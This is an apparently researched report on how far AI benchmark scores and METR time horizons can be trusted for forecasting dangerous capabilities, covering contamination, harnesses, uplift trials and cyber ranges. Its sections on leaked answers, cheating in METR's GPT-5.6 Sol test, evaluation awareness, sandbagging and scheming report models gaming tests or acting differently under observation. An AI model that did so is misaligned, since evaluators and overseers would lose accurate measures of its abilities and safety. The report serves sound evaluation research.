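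GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model used knowledge of the software's later release notes in its written reasoning to supply a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but they may not overstate the model's ability by that much. The model may have been able to repair the faults anyway and needed its memory only to satisfy unfair tests. In that case, contamination offset an unknown part of the bias from strict scoring.

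Contamination can also distort a trend. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. A forecaster who extends such a trend may expect dangerous abilities too early. Strict scoring may lead a forecaster to expect them too late.

Answers can also leak during a test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cheating also affected METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

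Withholding the test data makes contamination less likely. In July, NIST (2026) announced a programme in which developers voluntarily submit models for testing on data the developers can't see. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet cover the abilities behind the main catastrophe scenarios. NIST also cautions in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results from so few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

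A private benchmark still requires trust in the people who can see it. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI trained models on these problems, though its access does not show that it did.

A score can mislead even when the test is sound, if developers publish only their best results. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) name selective reporting as one reason benchmark results have become less trustworthy. They collected 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models. Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark they rank highest, had results for only 56 of those models.

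Suppose a developer runs a 40-task test five times and publishes the best score. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the best of five will be about 7.6 points above the model's average. Developers have a commercial reason to choose the highest score when a test measures general abilities. They may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, because it lets them release the model with fewer safeguards. Choosing the lowest score would make the model look safer than it is.

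### Scores that depend on the test software

An interactive test needs software called a harness, which passes information to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls what it can remember. A poor harness can hide much of what a model can do, a shortfall testers call under-elicitation.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and models are scored on how efficiently they solve them compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published both results on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and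 used compaction, which shortens a long conversation while keeping what the model needs from it.

The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. At equal settings, the gap between the two harnesses ranged from 35.9 to 80.5 points. It was widest at the low setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, so a smaller budget does not explain the Standard harness's lower scores.

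OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model had done badly, and OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

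Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points instead of 92.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A risk assessor usually cares more about the higher of the two scores, because attackers can choose their software, try many prompts and share whatever works. The most effective method may appear months after the official test.

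A test can show that a model has an ability if the scoring is sound and the answers have not leaked. But a failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompts or tools. The best score they get is therefore a lower bound on ability, while showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound. For example, if a regulator required extra safeguards above 80% on some test, a model with Astra's two scores would need the safeguards under one harness but not the other.

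Good elicitation can also overstate risk when the concern is an unskilled user, because a laboratory with expert staff and custom software may get far better results from a model than that user could. Anyone estimating risk from a score therefore needs to state whose use of the model it represents. Evaluators have no settled rules for such choices. NIST published draft guidance in January 2026, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

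### Models that recognise a test

Advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score will not represent its behaviour elsewhere. The direction of the bias depends on how the behaviour changes. A model may act more cautiously under observation, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also act more recklessly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences, or use its knowledge of the test to get a higher score.

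Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests in *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 413 records of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. A record's score was the share of the model's answers that were "test". They calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

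Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, because they prompted the models to think about testing. The records of ordinary use came from public sources and may differ from a developer's real traffic. The wording of the questions also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 classified about 60% of the Cybench records as tests when asked one question and at least 95% when asked another.

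Some researchers instead count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite two such counts. Apollo Research observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in a study of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. The two results are not directly comparable, because the rate depends on the test scenarios as well as the model.

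These counts miss awareness that a model does not put into words. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely low rates of visible awareness but treats them as a lower bound, partly because developers reveal only some of their models' reasoning. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

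There is much less evidence about how awareness affects results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed signs of this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look safer than it was. But Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8 and described the trend as worth watching.

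A model that recognises a Cybench exercise as artificial may still do its best, in which case its score is unaffected. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often this happens in real tests. Evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether a model was unable to solve a task or was holding back.

### Which way each bias pushes a risk estimate

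Experts generally infer more uplift from a higher score, so a score that is too low normally makes the risk estimate too low. Several biases can affect one test, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The bias sizes in the table come from particular benchmarks and models, so an assessor cannot simply use them to correct another test's score.

| Source of bias | Effect on the score | Known size | Effect on the risk estimate |
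|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys and overly strict tests | Too low | Errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, most of which appear to have lowered scores; serious faults in at least 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks | Too low |
| Tests that accept incomplete work | Too high | Main fault in 4.1% to 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks | Too high |
| Training on test material | Too high | Effect on scores unknown; GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks out of 500 | Too high |
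| Selective reporting | Too high for abilities a developer advertises; possibly too low for dangerous ones | Unknown | Either |
| Under-elicitation | Too low | 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35.9 to 80.5 points for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Too low |
| Elicitation beyond the user's skill | Too high for that user | Unknown | Too high for that user |
| Different behaviour in a recognised test | Either | Recognition measured at 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing; effect on scores unknown | Too low if the model behaves better in tests, too high if it behaves worse |
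| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Unknown | Too low |

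## How uncertain are METR's time horizons and the forecasts built on them?

Most benchmarks soon become saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all the tasks, and then measure little further progress. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, stays useful for longer because it puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Forecasters can therefore fit a single trend to models released since 2019. An individual horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but forecast dates depend more on how fast the trend rises and which horizon forecasters choose as the point where danger begins.

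### From test results to a horizon

The current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

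A model typically attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting software chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

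horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve predicts a success rate of about 91% on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon.

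A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model's success rate on individual tasks near its horizon can also be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

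METR allows for this in two ways. It gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so that 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. It also calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each new sample. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

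*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, so the top is more than 12 times the bottom. METR's first estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote in a commentary for METR that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

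### METR's audit of Opus 4.6

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. The software subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit it was maximising. This technique, called regularization, often helps stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

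The mistake prompted METR to review its other statistical choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which was then the model closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure, because the data constrain the fitted curve least near that limit.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
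| Use of private tasks only | Usually within 5% to 10%; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with 0% to 60% possible |

METR's published intervals account only for uncertainty from the selection of tasks. The other effects add uncertainty beyond that, and most of them lower recent time horizons.

The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of passing a very easy task, a single failure counts heavily against the fit, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower. METR showed this effect by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

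Other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. To compare the curves, METR removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Several other curves did about as well as METR's standard one, so the data give little reason to prefer 12 hours to 8 or 9.

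About 15% of the tasks are public, and a model might have seen them in training. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop comes from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at such optimisation problems. The drop therefore probably reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result, rather than contamination.

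The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to chance. When a task's recorded time is too high, a model that solves it gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

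Because the noise in the existing times can't be removed, METR estimated its effect by adding more. It added increasing amounts of noise to the data, fitted a trend to the resulting horizons, and extended that trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. With private tasks alone, it was 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the bottom of the published interval. METR stresses that this correction is very uncertain, since adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

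A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), points partly in the other direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. The reanalysis found that including these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

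### Near the top of the suite

These problems get worse as models approach the longest tasks. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so a very capable model fails few tasks, which makes it hard to locate the point where its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

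Cheating caused even more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR looks for such attempts with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. METR's estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR did not consider the results robust. Counting cheated attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. Failure is the natural choice for measuring whether a model can do the work, but a model that cheats might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

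The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap is wider than Opus 4.6's interval, and it comes from the scoring rule, which a bootstrap would not vary.

Some forecasters now estimate horizons indirectly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the rule still holds beyond the range METR can check.

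Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presented new evidence on public models. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single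 time horizon would hide this difference between work that software can check and work that requires judgement.

### What the critics dispute

METR most readily accepts the criticism that it has too few long tasks. In the audit, it called task selection the main source of uncertainty. In the earlier commentary, the METR researcher defends the measure by saying it was designed to find a rate of improvement over several orders of magnitude, which it can do even if each point is imprecise. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds barely changes the slope of a trend that now reaches many hours.

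This defence works well for errors that affect all models equally. If every human time were twice the correct value, every horizon would double and the trend would keep the same slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation he tried. The defence is weaker for errors that grow with task length. Most of the longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, and METR's Tom Cunningham points out that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time, but he could not test this without more data from METR.

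Critics also object that the tasks are unrealistic because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by software, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to specify. METR agrees and warns that its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone familiar with the project could. Its researchers found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company succeeded on 35% of real research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

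METR replies that time horizons for other kinds of work also grow roughly exponentially, but differ in length. Horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecaster therefore needs a separate starting horizon for each kind of work, even if the growth rates are similar. Applying the same growth rate to an untested field requires a further assumption.

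Another dispute concerns the shape of the trend over time. METR's original paper compared exponential growth with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date, and the exponential fitted much better. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential. METR considers it a poor choice, since horizons have shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that horizons will never level off.

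METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one, fitted it to 26 AI systems, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

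Their two models predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's best logistic curve on all 12 measures, and put some older AI models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and their estimates of the systems' underlying ability almost matched METR's chart when plotted. The concern is about horizons beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks to test whether the relationship is straight, flat or steep. If it is flat there, horizons could jump with little real improvement, and if it is steep, they would grow more slowly.

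### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. If horizons double every D days, the time to get from today's horizon H to a required horizon R is

waiting time = D × log₂(R / H)

A time horizon has to double 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 196.5 days for models since 2019. The table applies each doubling time to Opus 4.6's horizon and rounds the waiting times to the nearest ten days.

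| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | D = 89 days | D = 131 days | D = 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 340 days | 500 days | 750 days |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 660 days | 970 days | 1,450 days |

Counting from the model's release in February 2026, the time horizon would reach one work-month between early 2027 and early 2028, and one work-year between late 2027 and early 2030.

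A twofold error in today's horizon, in either direction, has a modest effect, moving the forecast date by one doubling time, or 131 days at the middle rate. Using only private tasks would lower the starting horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes and add about 97 days. The full interval for Opus 4.6 has a larger effect. It runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is between 5 and 1.3 doublings from the target, so the wait at the middle rate could be from about 650 days down to 175.

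An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so its effect grows with the distance to the target. Using METR's slowest rate instead of its fastest delays the forecast date for a work-month horizon by about 410 days and for a work-year horizon by almost 800. Choosing a work-year instead of a work-month as the target adds 3.6 doublings, or about 470 days at the middle rate, and more testing can't settle which target is right. METR's researcher also warns that it is unclear what such long horizons mean. People usually collaborate on projects that last for months, but every task in the suite is self-contained.

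A forecast of when models will reach a time horizon of one work-month would depend almost entirely on how METR scores cheating if it started from GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the scoring, the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours, which is nearly four doublings short of a work-month, or more than 270 hours, which is already longer than one.

METR calculated the three doubling times before it corrected the regularization mistake in March. The correction lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so it should lengthen the doubling times a little. For example, a two-year trend with a doubling time of 89 days contains 8.2 doublings. If the correction lowered the final horizon by 20% and left the first unchanged, it would remove about 0.3 of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days. This change is small compared with the difference between 89 and 196.5 days.

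Errors in the estimated current horizon and its growth rate are also correlated. If luck or a few favourable tasks raise the newest model's measured horizon, the starting point is too high and the trend looks too steep, and both errors make the forecast date too early. Treating them as independent would therefore make the forecast look more precise than it is.

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to tell from one new result whether progress has sped up. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, then measured about 12 hours. By 5 March she considered her forecast much too conservative. Taken literally, the two models' results imply a doubling every two months. But METR's intervals for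 them overlap between about 5 and 20 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the comparison is somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, but it is not precise enough to establish a new trend from two points.

### How AI Futures uses the trend

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to take over coding. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. To forecast when it will arrive, the group must judge how long a time horizon such a system would need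 and whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate.

There is a reasonable argument that the doublings must eventually come faster. An AI that could do everything people can do, over any length of time, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. AI Futures represents this with a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before.

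A simplified version with fixed calendar times shows why this parameter matters so much. Let the first doubling take D days and each later one take g times as long as the one before it. Then k doublings take

D × (1 − g^k) / (1 − g)

With D at 131 days, the 7.4 doublings from 12 hours to a work-year take about 1.9 years if g is 0.9, 2.6 years if g is 1, and 3.7 years if g is 1.1. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 100 work-years, the times become 2.8, 5.0 and 10.1 years. When g is 0.9, the total cannot exceed ten times the first doubling time, or about 3.6 years, however long the required horizon is. A change in g that would be hard to detect in the existing data can therefore shift the forecast date of a distant milestone by years.

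In AI Futures' full model, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, according to METR's researcher, who notes that there is little data on the parameter. A factor-of-two error in today's horizon would have a far smaller effect. More tasks and better human timings would improve the horizon estimates, but would provide little evidence about how horizons will grow at lengths nobody has tested.

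AI Futures also uses other evidence. It revised its timelines in November 2026 after METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, with a range of 47 to 87. That is a large assumption, because the index covers one company's models and combines many benchmarks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed that timelines should be shorter, but disagreed with AI Futures about the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, which he put at under 50%.

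## Does a higher score mean more danger in the real world?

Rising scores and time horizons matter for risk only if the tested tasks have enough in common with the work of causing harm. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, because they can't observe intelligence or personality directly, and AI researchers have borrowed their terms. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Predictive validity, one aspect of it, is how well test results predict performance elsewhere. A written exam on laboratory methods could measure knowledge well but predict poorly who can keep cells alive in a dish.

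### What benchmark designers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then chose the final set and answered a fixed list of questions about each article.

About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even authors who merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Only 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same article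 agreed only moderately. The articles date from 2024 or earlier and few concern dangerous abilities, so the review is better evidence about the field's habits than about any particular cyber or biology test.

Researchers have also tried to measure construct validity statistically. This is difficult because larger language models do better at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks have no particular skill in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, compares two existing ways of inferring a few underlying abilities from many scores. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, allow for measurement error but don't account for the size of the language model, so the main "ability" they find is mostly size. Observational scaling laws, which computer scientists developed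 to predict performance on new tasks, don't account for measurement error and fit the known benchmarks too closely.

Kearns combines the latent factor model with the scaling law. In the combined model, size influences a language model's abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, apart from some measurement error. Kearns fitted all three to results from a public leaderboard. The combined model fitted the data better than the latent factor model, after allowing for complexity, and predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better than the scaling law did.

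This is progress on whether scores predict other scores. Testing whether they predict harm would require many AI models with both a known score and a known amount of harm, and nobody has such data. A correlation over time would not be enough, because if cyber scores and cybercrime both rise for five years, they will be correlated even if one has nothing to do with the other.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't solve this problem if they all test the same part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model writes code that exploits a flaw. In the ransomware example, that skill helps criminals get into a network but is much less useful for finding the valuable data or getting a victim to pay.

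### Trials with novices

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working laboratory. Half could use the internet without AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials they needed. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus, which together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

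Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 1.6% and 17%. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The specialists and forecasters they surveyed also overestimated, predicting 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

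After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues used a Bayesian model to pool the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. The interval includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a large one (2.5), but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for these models and users. For the whole core sequence, rather than a single task, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

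Other results suggest that the models helped, but only to a limited extent. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. But the models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach tacit skill, which is hard to put into words, better than reading instructions does.

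On computer-based biology problems, models of the same generation helped far more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult written and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had taken four of the tests, and novices with AI did better than them on three. The 4.16 figure measures accuracy on questions and the 1.42 figure measures success at a laboratory bench, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. But anyone who had used the first to forecast the second would have expected much more uplift than the laboratory trial found.

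*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial of cyber skills at the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted complete attack sequences, half of them with AI. The effects of AI were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder sequences with or without it. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities.

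These trials are already dated. The laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before it ended. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers can test a whole attack without human participants by using a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges, and gives each model network access and a goal. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability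 advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model, for GPT-5.5, and for a second range called Cooling Tower.

Zero Energy, the hardest range so far, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and adds that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The table gives Wilson intervals calculated from the published counts.

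| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

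Ten runs are too few to rank similar models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs. Shortly afterwards, AISI's May post reported 3 of 10, and that one extra success raised the rate by ten percentage points. The change from none to 12 of 12 on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance, but all twelve successes were against the same network, so they are a sample of one for company networks in general.

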